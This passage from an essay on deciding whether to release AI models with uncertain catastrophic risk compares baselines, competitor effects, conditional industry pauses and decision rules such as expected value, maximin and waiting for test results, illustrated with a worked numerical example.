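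Comparing each model with its predecessor allows risk to rise gradually, as Ziosi and colleagues warned. If each release is 10% riskier than the last, twenty releases raise the risk nearly sevenfold. Raman and colleagues tell developers to measure increases in risk against an "appropriate" base case, but most of the disagreement is about which base case is appropriate. A fixed one, such as the world before models of this kind, would at least keep the risk from rising unnoticed.

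A developer that subtracts the risk its rivals would create anyway should also subtract the benefits they would provide anyway. If four other models could help find the same cancer drug, releasing a fifth saves few additional lives. Companies tend to account for competitors when estimating the risks of release but ignore them when estimating the benefits. Accounting for competitors in both estimates makes the case for release much weaker, and sometimes leaves little reason either to release the model or to withhold it.

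The comparative answer also changes if the other companies can be persuaded to stop. If the four rivals would withdraw their models if the fifth company did too, the fifth company's decision affects the entire risk. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore consistent with a promise to pause if competitors do the same, but not with a promise to pause alone.

In September 2026 the heads of several companies moved towards such a promise. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to be paced and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's view. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied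 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

None of this bound anyone to slow down, but it does weaken the excuse that a company has no choice, because a company that believes its rivals are willing to stop can no longer assume they will continue. The evaluators also matter, because no company will rely on a joint pause unless someone can check that the others are keeping to it. In a modest precedent from 2001, an international tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear plant. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution about AI would likewise require states to cooperate.

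### The invented model with an unknown risk

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model can no longer say that its unmitigated risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, and nobody can narrow it further than between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A catastrophe would kill a million people, and the model would save 20 lives a year through better medicine. The risk limit is still 1 in 100,000, and the assessor credits the safeguards with reducing the risk a hundredfold.

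| How the assessor treats the range | Unmitigated risk per year | With hundredfold credit | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the top | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Averages, with every probability equally likely | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| Averages, with every tenfold step equally likely | About 1 in 690 | About 1 in 69,000 | 14 |
| Takes the middle of the tenfold steps | About 1 in 3,200 | About 1 in 320,000 | 3 |
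| Takes the bottom | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

**Expected value** compares the average number of deaths with the 20 lives saved. Under this rule, the assessor should withhold the model if she treats every probability as equally likely, and release it if she treats every tenfold range of probabilities as equally likely. The decision therefore depends on which assumption she makes. Both are reasonable ways to represent ignorance, and she has no evidence for choosing between them.

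The decision also depends on how much credit she gives the safeguards. If she thinks they are equally likely to reduce the risk tenfold or a thousandfold, she should average the share of the risk that remains, which is one-tenth in one case and one-thousandth in the other. The average is about one-twentieth, so the safeguards deserve twentyfold credit rather than a hundredfold, the geometric mean of the two reductions. Expected deaths then rise to about 250 or 70 a year, depending on how she averages the range, and she should withhold the model in either case.

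**A fixed threshold** does not count the 20 lives. If the developer is credited with a hundredfold reduction, the model passes when the regulator uses the middle of the tenfold steps and fails on either average. At the top of the range, the developer needs the full thousandfold reduction it originally claimed, and even that only brings the model exactly to the limit. Setting a limit therefore doesn't settle the decision unless the regulator also says which point in the range must meet it.

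**Worst-case choice** has two forms. Under maximin, the assessor compares the worst outcome of release, a million deaths, with the 20 lives a year lost by withholding the model. The assessor therefore withholds it, however good its safeguards are, unless withholding could also lead to a million deaths. In the milder form, the assessor takes the highest probability in the range and then calculates expected deaths as usual. If the safeguards are credited with reducing the risk a hundredfold, the result is 100 expected deaths and the assessor withholds the model, but with thousandfold credit the result is 10 and the assessor releases it. This form lets safeguards count, but the decision depends heavily on the top of the range. An assessor persuaded to lower it to 1 in 1,000 would release the model with only hundredfold credit.

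**Waiting for information** assumes that the uncertainty can be reduced. The OECD describes a "real options" approach to precaution, based on the idea from finance that paying to keep a choice open can be worthwhile when a mistake would be irreversible. As a simplified example, suppose the unmitigated risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, a year of tests would reveal which, and the model would be useful for five years.

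- If the developer releases it now, the average result is a net loss of about 150 lives over the five years.
- If the developer never releases it, the result is zero.
- If the developer waits a year and releases it only if the tests show the lower risk, the average result is a gain of about 40 lives.

Waiting can be the best choice even when immediate release would do more good than harm. If the model saved 60 lives a year, releasing it now would save about 50 lives on net, on average, over the five years. Waiting for the tests would save about 120, because the developer would not release the dangerous version.

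That advantage depends on the tests revealing something useful. If they revealed nothing, the developer would lose a year's benefit, and waiting would gain only about 40 lives, compared with 50 for immediate release. If a better model would replace this one within a year, waiting would gain nothing. If a rival offered attackers an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay would protect nobody. This is why a joint pause can be worth much more than a pause by one company.

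The developer could also use the year for a limited release, as the OECD would have done with the steam engine. A release to fifty hospitals would soon show how many lives the model saves, but very little about what an attacker could do with it, because the hospitals wouldn't try to attack it. Red teams would still have to find that out.
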